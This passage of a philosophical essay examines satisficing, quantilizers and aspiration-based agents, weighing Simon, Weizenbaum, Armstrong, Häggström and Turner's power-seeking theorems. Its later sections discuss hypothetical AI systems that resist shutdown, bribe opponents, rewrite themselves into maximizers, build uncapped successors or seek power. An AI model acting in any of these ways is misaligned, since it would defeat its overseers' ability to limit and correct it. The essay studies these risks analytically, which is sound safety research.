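Schmidtz doesn't think this makes satisficing a disguised calculation. Two people looking for a house may stop at the same one for different reasons. The satisficer stops because the house is good enough, while the optimizer stops because, like the bicycle shopper, she has worked out that looking further isn't worth it.

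But Schmidtz insists that satisficing is valuable only as a means. Like Pettit, he thinks that a seller with satisfactory offers of $200,000 and $210,000 can't justify taking the lower one by calling it satisfactory. He also distrusts Slote's story about the seller who won't wait. He thinks accepting at once seems sensible because, in real life, people sometimes regret turning down good offers. A philosopher can't remove that risk from the story and assume that readers' judgments no longer depend on it.

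Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation. A man who will settle for nothing less than a million dollars by age thirty has a standard for enough, but not a moderate one. Moderation concerns how much a person wants, and Schmidtz allows that someone may want to be moderate for its own sake. Slote's example is a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could be. Schmidtz suggests this may be because she wants time for her children, finds her mother a more useful model than some distant ideal, or simply prefers a moderate life.

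Of these accounts, Slote's most clearly sets a limit that is not merely a means. His hero stops at enough without aiming at any further good, much as a man may refuse to kill without expecting better consequences. Tucker's strict satisficer would also have such a limit, if anyone has good reason to be one. Satisficing as Byron and Schmidtz defend it does not, because it serves a better life overall. Moderation for its own sake is not merely a means either, but it is then one of the things the person wants, and a maximizer can include it in her utility. The best case for such a limit therefore rests on Slote's examples, which Schmidtz explains differently.

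Schmidtz raises a different problem for maximizing when he admits that a global optimum may not exist. He borrows a story about an immortal man with a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always worth waiting another day. The man mustn't wait forever, so he might as well pick an arbitrary day, such as New Year's Eve. More realistically, a man may have to choose between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him, with no common measure for the two. He can rule out anything that helps neither, but then he just has to pick. Both men would take the best option if there were one, so neither is settling for enough.

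### Is maximizing the special case?

Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, argues that economists have the relationship backward when they start from maximizing and treat satisficing as a restricted version of it, as they usually do. His argument draws on computability theory, the mathematics of what a step-by-step procedure can work out.

The theory deals largely with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. Velupillai interprets satisficing as a problem of this kind: does anything meet all of these conditions? One of his examples in symbolic logic has the same structure as the following puzzle. A host is thinking of inviting Ann, Ben and Cara, under five conditions:

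- At least one of them comes.
- Ben comes only if Ann does.
- Cara comes only if Ben does.
- Ann comes only if Cara does.
- There isn't room for all three.

The answer is no, since anyone who comes brings the other two. The host can find this out without ranking any guest lists.

To turn the puzzle into a maximization problem, write 1 for a guest who comes and 0 for one who doesn't. The first condition becomes

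x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1,

and the others become similar inequalities. Then drop the first condition and ask how large x₁ + x₂ + x₃ can be under the other four. The maximum is 0, which is less than 1, so the original puzzle has no solution. Velupillai calls this kind of conversion "purely mechanical" and concludes that optimization is a very special case of the decision problem.

But the conversion works both ways. Just as the host answered the yes-or-no question by finding the maximum, anyone who can answer such questions can use them to find a maximum. If the best option is worth a whole number between 0 and 1,000, ten questions such as "is anything worth at least 500?" are enough to find its value. So the argument doesn't show that one procedure is more basic than the other.

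Velupillai also compares satisficers with people who have to solve a problem in whole numbers, which is generally much harder than solving it when fractions are allowed. But either version can be a maximization problem, so the comparison doesn't show that satisficing is more general than maximizing. He also cites a theorem that no run of a system capable of universal computation can usefully be related to optimization in the economists' sense. But a general-purpose computer can find the largest number in a list, so the theorem can't mean that such a system never carries out a maximizing procedure.

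Velupillai is right that satisficing is not just an easier form of maximizing. With 60 possible guests there are more than 10¹⁸ guest lists, and when he wrote, nobody knew an efficient method for solving every puzzle of this type. If the conditions are strict enough, finding a satisfactory option can be as hard as finding the best one. Simon's chess player had an easier task because she could meet her standard after a short search.

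His argument fits Simon's example of the job seeker, which already showed that a satisficer can work without measuring everything on one scale, but it doesn't explain why someone should stop at enough. In a May 2000 letter that Velupillai quotes, Simon welcomed his mathematics but still described satisficing as something people fall back on when a decision is too complex to handle exactly.

### Aiming at a region

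Software can also pursue a goal without a common scale. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does this.

The user chooses several measures and marks out a region of acceptable totals, called the aspiration set. The region must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The agent must act so that its *expected* totals fall in the region. It never combines the measures into one score, and the user doesn't have to want more of any of them. Someone who asks for a cup of tea, for instance, doesn't want as much tea as possible.

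Suppose a machine buys fruit at three market stalls. At each one it can buy a bag of apples (6 pieces for €2), a box of oranges (2 pieces for €4) or nothing. The two measures are pieces of fruit and euros spent, and the user wants an average of 9 to 11 pieces for €4 to €6. The algorithm works like this:

1. Find three fixed plans whose expected totals form a triangle around some point in the region. (With more measures, it takes one more plan than there are measures.) Here the plans could be to buy nothing, always buy apples or always buy oranges. Their totals are (0, 0), (18, 6) and (6, 12).
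2. At each stall, choose one action freely. Also choose a possible counterweight in the direction of each corner of the triangle.
3. Give each of these actions its own target by shifting the current region, and shrinking it if necessary, until it fits within what the three plans can still achieve after that action.
4. Choose probabilities for the actions so that the average of their targets lies in the current region. Make the free choice as probable as possible.
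5. Draw an action at random with these probabilities. Then work out the target for whatever situation results.

To keep the sums short, follow only the center of the region, 10 pieces for €5.

| Stall | What the machine does | Average still needed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| First | Buys apples | 4 pieces for €3 |
| Second | Buys nothing | 4 pieces for €3 |
| Third | Tosses a coin between apples and oranges | Nothing |

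If the free choice at the first stall had been oranges, the machine could no longer have reached exactly 10 pieces for €5. It could, for example, toss a coin at that stall. After buying oranges, it would aim for a total of 11 pieces for €7, and after buying apples, 9 pieces for €3. The average would again be 10 pieces for €5.

Dima and colleagues prove that the method always meets a target that the triangle of plans can reach, provided the agent has a correct model of its world and the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. They have not proved how long it takes to find the starting plans, but in tests on random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

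The agent can use its free choice in step 2 to be cautious, favoring actions with few side effects or ones close to what people would do. The researchers advise against maximizing even these safety criteria and suggest using them to weight a random choice.

The agent does solve some maximization problems along the way, such as making the free choice as probable as possible. If there is only one measure, its starting plans can be the one that maximizes the measure and the one that minimizes it, so the agent works out how to maximize the measure but doesn't go on to maximize it.

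No utility function over the totals can reproduce the machine's choices, not even one that gives a utility of 1 to every acceptable result, as with the warehouse of paperclips. In the example, the machine comes home with either 12 pieces for €4 or 8 pieces for €6. Neither result is in the region, so the machine would reject a plan certain to produce either one. Yet, like the KL-penalized agent, it can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, which an expected utility maximizer never does.

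This is a difference in kind, though not obviously an advantage. Someone who shops every week may care only about the average, but a person who needs ten pieces of fruit for a party tonight will be disappointed whichever way the coin lands.

The agent passes the test of working without a single scale. Whether its limit is only a means depends on why the user set it. The limit is a precaution, like the quantilizer's cap, if she sets an upper bound because she fears what a maximizer would do, but it is part of her goal if she asks for one cup of tea because she wants one cup.

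### Oranges, apples and equivalence

Horkheimer and Adorno complained that modern society makes unlike things comparable by turning them into quantities. Like Simon's rule of separate minimums, an agent that never adds fruit to money seems to avoid at least some of this. How much it avoids depends partly on the shape of the region. The shopper's region is a rectangle, so extra fruit never makes up for overspending. But in an example from Dima and colleagues, the instruction is to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most €1 each, so one orange counts for exactly as much as one apple. They say that any trade-offs are built into the aspiration set, so the user makes unlike things equivalent before the agent starts.

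Even a rectangle allows trade-offs within each measure, because a surplus on one occasion can make up for a shortage on another. This is harmless with fruit, but a hospital machine that aimed only at the right average dose could give one patient double and another nothing. The hospital could use a separate measure for each patient, or measure the probability of a serious mistake. The machine would then still accept a low enough probability of harming a patient. Simon's job seeker is stricter, because she requires every possible outcome to meet her minimums.

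Separate measures can still be an improvement. The two managers of Milwaukee's playgrounds could have agreed on a minimum area of grass and a minimum number of hours of supervised play without deciding how much grass an hour of play is worth. Horkheimer and Adorno would object that the green oasis had become a number of square meters, and that anything else that made it an oasis would count only if somebody found a way to measure it. So giving up the common scale answers their complaint about exchange but not their complaint about reducing things to amounts.

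Lacking a common scale for values is also different from being content with enough. Someone may want as much as possible of two things and be unable to say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Richardson (2009), in *Satisficing*, agrees that people constantly have to trade off values with no common measure, and that they therefore cannot optimize. But he considers this point fairly banal and distinguishes it from satisficing as a specific strategy.

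Schmidtz, who defends rational choice, comes close to Horkheimer and Adorno on this point. He says that happiness at home cannot make up for a ruined career, because the different parts of a person's happiness are not interchangeable. People get the most from their ideals, spouses and children when they value them for their own sake, and goals of that kind tend to become impossible to compare. A person could avoid painful choices by never caring about anything in this way, but Schmidtz thinks that person would lose too much.

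## Can these procedures judge their own ends?

Simon's account of reason came into direct conflict with the Frankfurt School's in the 1970s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had read Horkheimer, criticized Simon. In the mid-1960s, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists took it seriously. He came to blame a mechanical picture of human beings, which he thought Simon had stated especially plainly.

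### The ant and the lamppost

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon describes an ant walking across a beach. The ant's path is complicated mainly because the beach is, and the ant itself may be quite simple. Simon then replaces "ant" with "man" and says he believes the hypothesis holds even for "the whole man." Weizenbaum (1975), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, objects to the substitution. Simon had said that the fine detail of the ant's insides may be largely irrelevant to its outward behavior. Weizenbaum says that replacing the ant with a man makes everything inside the man irrelevant too.

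Simon drew his evidence largely from laboratory experiments in which people solved number puzzles, memorized things and learned concepts. Weizenbaum compares scientists to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. A researcher could also study people in grief or after a profound religious experience. But questions about values never come up in Simon's kind of experiment, so Weizenbaum thinks Simon and his colleagues will never consider the hypothesis refuted.

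That last charge goes too far. Simon's hypothesis is about how complicated the machinery of thought is, and an experiment on memory or puzzles could have shown it to be more complicated than he expected. He also limited his detailed argument to thinking and set aside the rest of the person. But Weizenbaum is right about a narrower point. When someone solves a puzzle in a laboratory, the experimenter has chosen the goal, so however well Simon's programs match what she does, they cannot show how she would decide whether a goal was worth having.

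### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum expanded the attack in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which has a chapter called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason." He writes there that instrumental reason can make decisions, but that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing," a passage Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*. Weizenbaum grants that a computer might reach correct decisions in a court or a psychiatric clinic, but he thinks it would do so on grounds no human being should accept.

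A University of St Andrews lecture on *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives an example from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought moral opposition would not be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of land mines instead. In Weizenbaum's terms, they decided on a less terrible means to the same military end, but never chose the end itself.

Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), traces the argument of Weizenbaum's book to Horkheimer, to whom Weizenbaum explicitly refers. Like Horkheimer, Weizenbaum says he is fighting the imperialism of instrumental reason, not reason itself. Sarasin finds the argument nostalgic and contradictory, and cites the novelist Stanisław Lem, who thought the dangers lay in the world's power structures, not in technology. Lem's objection seriously challenges Weizenbaum's account of what computers do to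 society, but it doesn't help Simon explain how people could reason about ends.

Two researchers in artificial intelligence replied more directly. One of them, Benjamin Kuipers, accepts in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that value judgments do not follow from scientific descriptions, and that scientists who find value judgments trivial may forget this. But he thinks a computer would make a bad judge for a technical reason. A judge has to share much of the culture of the people in court, and an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from an intelligent machine. Kuipers's objection weakens if someone narrows that gulf, whereas Weizenbaum wanted a limit based on what people ought to do.

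In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), John McCarthy argues against Weizenbaum that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a computer and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are at fault, not rationality. Simon later said much the same about *Mein Kampf*. This is a good defense when the wrong assumption is a factual error, such as a false casualty figure. But if the wrong assumption is a war's aim, McCarthy needs some way to tell that an aim is wrong, and Weizenbaum's complaint was that calculation does not provide one.

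### A limit to quantification

In *Wisdom and Machines*, the most useful review and a sympathetic one, Angus (1979) writes that Weizenbaum had given up looking for an upper bound on machine intelligence. The problem is "not to find a quantitative limit but rather a limit to quantification." A quantilizer's q and a satisficer's aspiration level are quantitative limits. They restrict how far an agent goes along a scale that somebody must already have chosen.

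Angus illustrates the point with the schoolroom rule that you can't add apples and oranges, although you can if you count both as pieces of fruit. Arithmetic works equally well for apples, oranges and fruit, so a pupil can't use it to decide which of these to count. She has to know what the sum is for, because a cook making apple pie should leave out the oranges, while a teacher handing out one piece of fruit per child should include them.

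But Angus also says that the book, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, leaves the reader wondering what concept of judgment could overcome instrumental reason. Weizenbaum stresses that people understand things in context, from experience. If good judgment meant staying within a familiar context, however, nobody could use it to criticize that context. A judge who had grown up among slaveholders, for example, could have plenty of context and experience and still accept slavery.

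Weizenbaum also describes hearing "with the third ear" a living truth beyond any standard of proof (quoted in Sarasin), and in a closing plea he asks people to have the courage to explore their inner and outer worlds (quoted in Capurro 2022, *Joseph Weizenbaum*). But fanatics believe they hear such truths too, and some of them have courage. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum says his main point was that no single way of seeing the world is enough. That is a reason to consult several, but it leaves open how to decide when they disagree.

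Angus thinks judgment would require bringing out the relevant parts of a context and assessing specialized ideas in terms of shared concerns. This is close to what Habermas calls communicative reason, which people exercise when they reach agreement through argument. Angus's account is only a sketch, but it describes judgment as a task that can be done well or badly.

### What moves an aspiration level

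Mild optimizers can adjust some of their own settings without judging their ends, though the two can look alike. A satisficer's aspiration level, for instance, rises when the search is easy and falls when it is hard. Suppose a burglar wants to steal $2,000 a night. On a street of unlocked doors he soon expects $4,000, and on a street of alarmed houses he settles for $500. Simon's rule describes him as well as it describes the house seller. If burglary becomes hard enough, he may give it up without having judged it wrong.

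A failed search can sometimes teach a person something about their aim, but the failure itself doesn't distinguish a foolish demand from a good one. A man who can't find a friend who always agrees with him would do well to stop wanting one. A woman whose search for an honest business partner fails in the same way should still care about honesty, even if she has to work alone.

Under this rule, people can also come to be satisfied with too little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has been poor all her life may ask for very little and be satisfied with it. Her aspiration level has adjusted as Simon says it will, but that doesn't show that she has reason to want only a little.

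Other designs leave even less to the agent. In the method of Dima and colleagues, the user sets the region of acceptable results. A bounded optimal program is the best by a measure its designer supplies. Slote's office worker has a reason to stop, which is that she has enough, but this does not involve judging whether snacks are worth wanting.

### Who sets q?

A quantilizer can't detect that its ranking is bad. If a programmer reversed all the scores, so that the worst action came first, it would carry out the same four steps in the same way. The same is true of a maximizer. Changing q changes how heavily a quantilizer relies on its ranking, but no value of q makes it check the ranking against anything else.

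The designer normally sets q, although an agent could calculate it. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, an agent that knew only that the hidden harm averaged at most k could guarantee itself

1000.5 − 500q − k/q,

which is highest when q = √(k/500). If k rises from 10 to 40, the best q doubles from about 0.14 to about 0.28.

So the agent becomes more cautious when the potential harm is greater. But k is measured in points of score, so someone first has to decide how many points a broken leg is worth and whose injuries count. An agent that gave no weight to injuries to strangers would set k too low and then correctly calculate the best q for that k. The formula converts a judgment about harm into a degree of caution, but it can't correct a bad judgment.

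### What a human base distribution carries in

The base distribution is the most promising place to look for a judgment about ends. A shop assistant who wants to raise the day's takings will hardly ever rob a customer, and usually won't even think of it. A quantilizer whose base distribution comes from the actions of shop assistants therefore starts with many of their moral restraints, including ones that nobody has written down. Some of these restraints exist because people thought hard about how to live. The quantilizer benefits from that thinking without having done it, as a child does when she tells the truth because the adults around her do.

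This is a real advantage over a maximizer that considers every possible action. But the quantilizer then ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal it was given, and this tends to remove the people who object to the goal. Suppose a company tells 100 clerks to sell pensioners an insurance policy that almost never pays out. After thinking about it, 30 of them refuse and 70 sell it. If a sale scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the results are as follows:

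| Policy | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 30% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.9 | 22% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 5.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.7 or less | 0% |

Nearly a third of the base distribution consists of refusals by people who had judged the end and rejected it, and a moderate amount of optimization removes all of these refusals. A milder quantilizer keeps more of them, but only an agent that does not optimize at all keeps them all. A designer could give refusals a high score when the order is wrong, but she would then have to judge the order herself.

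Restraints that rule out robbing customers survive much better because almost everyone shares them, but common bad customs can survive for the same reason. An accurate record of how American landlords chose tenants in 1950 would have included a great many who turned Black applicants away, and a quantilizer built on that record would have inherited the practice. Suppose that only one landlord in 100 ignored race. With q = 0.1, the same cap that keeps rare disasters unlikely would let the quantilizer ignore race at most one time in ten, and only if doing so scored well.

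A human base distribution is still likely to be much safer than none, and a designer can remove customs she recognizes as unjust. But the people whose actions make up the distribution, or the designer who edits it, judge the ends, not the quantilizer. It receives their conclusions as frequencies, without the reasons needed to determine when a conclusion no longer applies.

### Goals that emerge from the work

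Simon has a better answer than any of these adjustments. In a chapter on social planning that he added to *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1981, he discusses "designing without final goals." Planners can't foresee the distant future, so their so-called final goals are really standards for choosing the situation they will leave to their successors. He suggests leaving those successors plenty of options and avoiding irreversible commitments.

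Simon compares this kind of planning to painting in oils. A painter adds a patch of color with some purpose in mind, and seeing how it changes the pattern gives her a purpose she did not have when she started. He also cites the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh. Critics argued about whether the first plans were beautiful, but he thinks their main effect was to show that the city could have an attractive center, which led people to attempt much more.

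This corrects the oversimplified view that an agent receives a goal and then looks for means. It also fits satisficing well. A painter who held out for the best possible first patch of paint would never get to the second, but someone who takes a good enough step can learn from it what to want next.

But a goal can emerge without being any good. A man who goes to a casino to keep a friend company may leave wanting to gamble. Pittsburgh's renewal went on to clear much of the Lower Hill District, a largely Black neighborhood, and displaced about 8,000 people. Defenders and opponents of the clearance disagreed about whether the new goals were worth having, and knowing that the goals had grown out of earlier work doesn't help either side. The painter does somewhat better, because she can judge her new idea and reject it as trite. Simon describes how she gets the idea but says much less about what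 would justify rejecting it.

### Making an end more exact

Aristotle said that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends." Henry Richardson, who also wrote on satisficing, developed a detailed account of such deliberation in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Richardson argues that people often start with an end too vague to act on and reason about it by *specifying* it. They add details of what, when, how or for whom, so that whatever meets the new version also meets the old one.

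McCarthy and Weizenbaum did this during their quarrel. Weizenbaum pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, "cures" certain mental disorders but does patients terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that it doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He treated this as a disagreement about a word, but his version makes the end more exact. A doctor who accepts it aims to leave the patient's personality intact as well as remove the disorder.

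McCarthy had a reason for choosing the narrower aim of removing the disorder while leaving the personality intact. Doctors treat mental illness for the sake of the person who has it. The narrower aim makes sense of this, while the broader one would allow them to destroy the person in order to remove the illness. Leaving the personality intact is not a means of removing the disorder, and may make that harder. Nor did McCarthy compare the two aims by how well they served a third. Richardson's standard relies on the same kind of reason: a good specification fits a person's other ends, and the ends explain and support one another. When they can't all be made to fit, the person may have to give one up.

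This gives Horkheimer's critics a partial answer to his worry about subjective reason. The city council choosing between a hospital and a concert hall can ask what kind of city it hoped for when it wanted both, and find that one of the plans no longer fits. It doesn't have to look for a higher aim that both would serve.

But the madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war has attitudes that fit together perfectly, so coherence gives him no reason to stop. Richardson can fairly reply that real people hardly ever have such tidy ends, and that even a fanatic usually cares about something his cause will destroy. So the method is useful against most bad ends, but not all possible ones. Simon could accept nearly all of the method, since he allowed people to argue about a value when it affected their other values.

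Simon's job seeker could also use the result. If she realizes that she wanted pleasant work because she wanted to get home in a good mood, she might add a minimum standard for the journey home. But the satisficing procedure only involves lowering a standard or widening the search, so nothing in it would lead her to work out why she had the standard.

### Would an intelligent agent question its goals?

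Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent would judge its ends whether or not its designers planned for this. They oppose Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think a machine would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

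Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. According to the usual argument, it could work out that bribing its opponent would help it win, that it must not let anyone switch it off, and even that it should kill all humans, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. To think of bribery, the program has to look beyond the game and consider what else is relevant, and they see no reason why it should stop before considering whether its goal is a good one.

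They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. The comparison does not quite support their conclusion, because a general who gives up a battle to win the war is still looking for means to victory. To judge her end, she would have to ask whether her side ought to win.

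Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to preserving ecosystems needs some standard for which goal is better. Since it has not yet changed its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips, and keeping the old goal will usually produce more of them.

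There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximizer replaces its goal completely, but only because the change serves its old goal.

Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a system. In the weaker sense, the system can consider the thought; in the stronger sense, it would also accept it. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, as it could consider any other claim, without accepting that it is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, and greater intelligence would help the program see this. Present language models can explain why some goals are worse than others, so the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list are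 accessible to them in the weaker sense.

This seems a good reply for an agent with one fixed final goal, because such an agent has nothing else to judge the goal by. People usually have several ends and no settled ranking of them, so they can use some to criticize others, as McCarthy did when he used the patient's personality to criticize a definition of "cure." Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion, and offers a heroin addict who robs his poor mother as a human approximation of wholehearted dedication. But many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and it would be strange to call that wish confused.

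A satisficer's position differs somewhat from that of Häggström's maximizer. If it already has its 100 paperclips and they are safe enough by its own standard, switching to ecosystems does not set back its current goal. It therefore has no reason either to refuse the new goal or to prefer it.

Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them were enough to make it act on them. He is skeptical that all three conditions hold, and philosophers dispute each of them. Even if the first two held, a quantilizer that discovered a moral truth would add it to its beliefs and keep ranking its actions by the same utility function, since none of its four steps allows a belief to change that function.

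## Does a limit on optimization last?

The actions a quantilizer ranks may include rewriting its own four steps or building a machine that follows different ones. A satisficer can also come across such a plan. If mild agents tend to turn into maximizers, or to seek the same means as maximizers, their mildness looks like something added to instrumental reason rather than a change in it.

### Becoming a maximizer

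The best-known argument that a satisficer's limit won't last comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he imagines a machine that values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. A 90 percent chance of ten paperclips is enough, so the machine doesn't need to keep recounting them.

Now suppose the machine can rewrite itself. If U is the number of paperclips, then in general

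E[U | a maximizer of U is at work] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U is at work],

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) So whenever it would be acceptable to leave a satisficer in charge, it would also be acceptable to put a maximizer in charge. If the alternative is to work out a complicated plan, turning into a maximizer may be the easiest acceptable plan to find.

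The title claims more than this argument proves. The satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, but it needn't have a reason to become one either. It stops at the first good enough plan it finds, which could be bending ten pieces of wire or rewriting its own code to become a maximizer.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example where a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he gives her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too few. As a maximizer she would turn down the 9 to get the 10 and could expect exactly 9, so she has to become one to meet her standard.

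Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. But the only acceptable strategy is to refuse the 9 and wait for the 10, which is what a maximizer would do.

Another reader objected that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place, and argued that if Sally's utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips, she would gain nothing by maximizing their number. Armstrong replied that she would then already be a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. This is a fair reply to that proposal, but it doesn't apply to an agent for which too much is as unacceptable as too little.

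Armstrong later described such agents himself, giving a satisficer an upper bound as well as a lower one in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017) develops the idea with a machine that aims for an expected utility between 4 and 6. It can't hand control to a maximizer that would get 10, but it can hand control to a machine with a 50% chance of maximizing with all its power and a 50% chance of doing nothing, because the average is 5. Aspiration-based agents, which aim at a region of expected totals, need extra safety criteria to rule out mixtures like this.

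The machine may also abandon its original rule. Suppose it wants an average value above 4 and below 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, and one will be removed at random before it chooses. If the 11 is removed, neither remaining action meets the target. The machine does better to commit beforehand to choosing 0 over 4, 4 over 11, and 11 over 0, which averages 5 across the three cases. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them. A machine with an unstable limit can therefore give up its original rule without becoming a maximizer.

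### Passing the rule on

Demski and Garrabrant have a similar worry about quantilizers. They write that a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds another agent. It ranks possible successors by expected utility, just as it ranks its other options, and a maximizer is likely to rank high.

The cap still limits how often a quantilizer builds an uncapped maximizer. Suppose people in its position would build one in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000 decisions. But over 1,000 such decisions, the chance that it builds at least one can reach nearly 10 percent, and one may be enough to defeat the limit, because the new machine has no cap. The protection is even weaker if the base distribution comes from programmers, who write optimizing software every day.

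Satisficers have one advantage when it comes to trusting a successor. An agent that builds a more capable successor can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs some other reason to trust it. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning runs into a logical inconsistency, while one that trusts its future self for no reason may put a task off forever, because it can always do it later. Researchers have found ways to avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers that aim at a threshold.

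But to trust a successor in this sense, a satisficer only has to establish that the successor will reach the threshold. A maximizer could pass that check, so the successor might keep the satisficer's goal without keeping its limit on optimization.

### Keeping options open

An agent could also stay mild and still tend, as a maximizer does, to favor choices that keep more outcomes within reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many mild decision rules have this tendency.

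Their simplest example comes from the arcade game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost catches him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each represents a possible goal. In the table, the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, and the quantilizer starts from equal probabilities.

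| Value of being caught | Number of goals | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives | Quantilizer (q = ½) survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The maximizer and the quantilizer favor survival under four goals and being caught under two. The satisficer favors survival under two goals and is evenly split under the other four, so it never favors being caught. Averaged over the six goals, all three agents survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignored its goal and picked one of the three outcomes at random would do the same, since two of those outcomes require survival.

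The general result depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. In this case, a rule is retargetable if, whenever it favors being caught, someone can make it favor survival by swapping the utilities of two outcomes. The result applies when one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains n copies of the set another choice leads to. If the values of any utility function are then reassigned among the outcomes in every possible way, at least n times as many of the resulting goals favor the larger set as the smaller one.

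This holds for any rule that chooses outcomes by their expected utilities alone, including one that seeks the lowest utility. A rule that always goes left is an exception, because changing the goal doesn't redirect it.

An agent's competence also matters. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, so most goals about the final screen favor leaving. But the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to find the way out, so changing its goal can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce agents that are easier to redirect and therefore more prone to seek power.

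The theorem for quantilizers applies only when the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random, which rarely gets a driver anywhere. A base distribution of human actions differs from both. If people in Pac-Man's place went left 98 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = ½ could at most double the 2 percent chance of going another way, so it would survive at most 4 percent of the time whatever its goal. Similarly, if people hardly ever seize power, a quantilizer that imitates them has some protection against doing so, which a satisficer choosing at random among acceptable outcomes lacks.

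*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes Turner and others' earlier theorem about maximizers, on which this one builds. In that theorem, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad points out that this is very different from wanting to disempower humanity, since an agent could use such power to save the whales. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too.

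He also proposes replacing the machine's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine can only count sheep and from which it can't return. Dreamland offers more outcomes than staying active does, so by the theorem most goals now favor going there. If machines would behave that way, designers can easily stop them. But if a sensible machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting outcomes was already a poor guide to its behavior.

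Thorstad's most important objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by reassigning its utilities. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 acts on those values, not on the same values swapped. Even if there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, it isn't a matter of luck that he helps.

This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability, since developers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities. The theorem works better as a comparison. The argument that most goals reward keeping options open gives nearly as much reason to fear satisficers as maximizers, so anyone Thorstad persuades to reject it for maximizers can reject it for satisficers too. But the theorem doesn't measure how *far* an agent goes to keep its options open, which is where a modest goal might make the most difference.

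### A penalty that stays small

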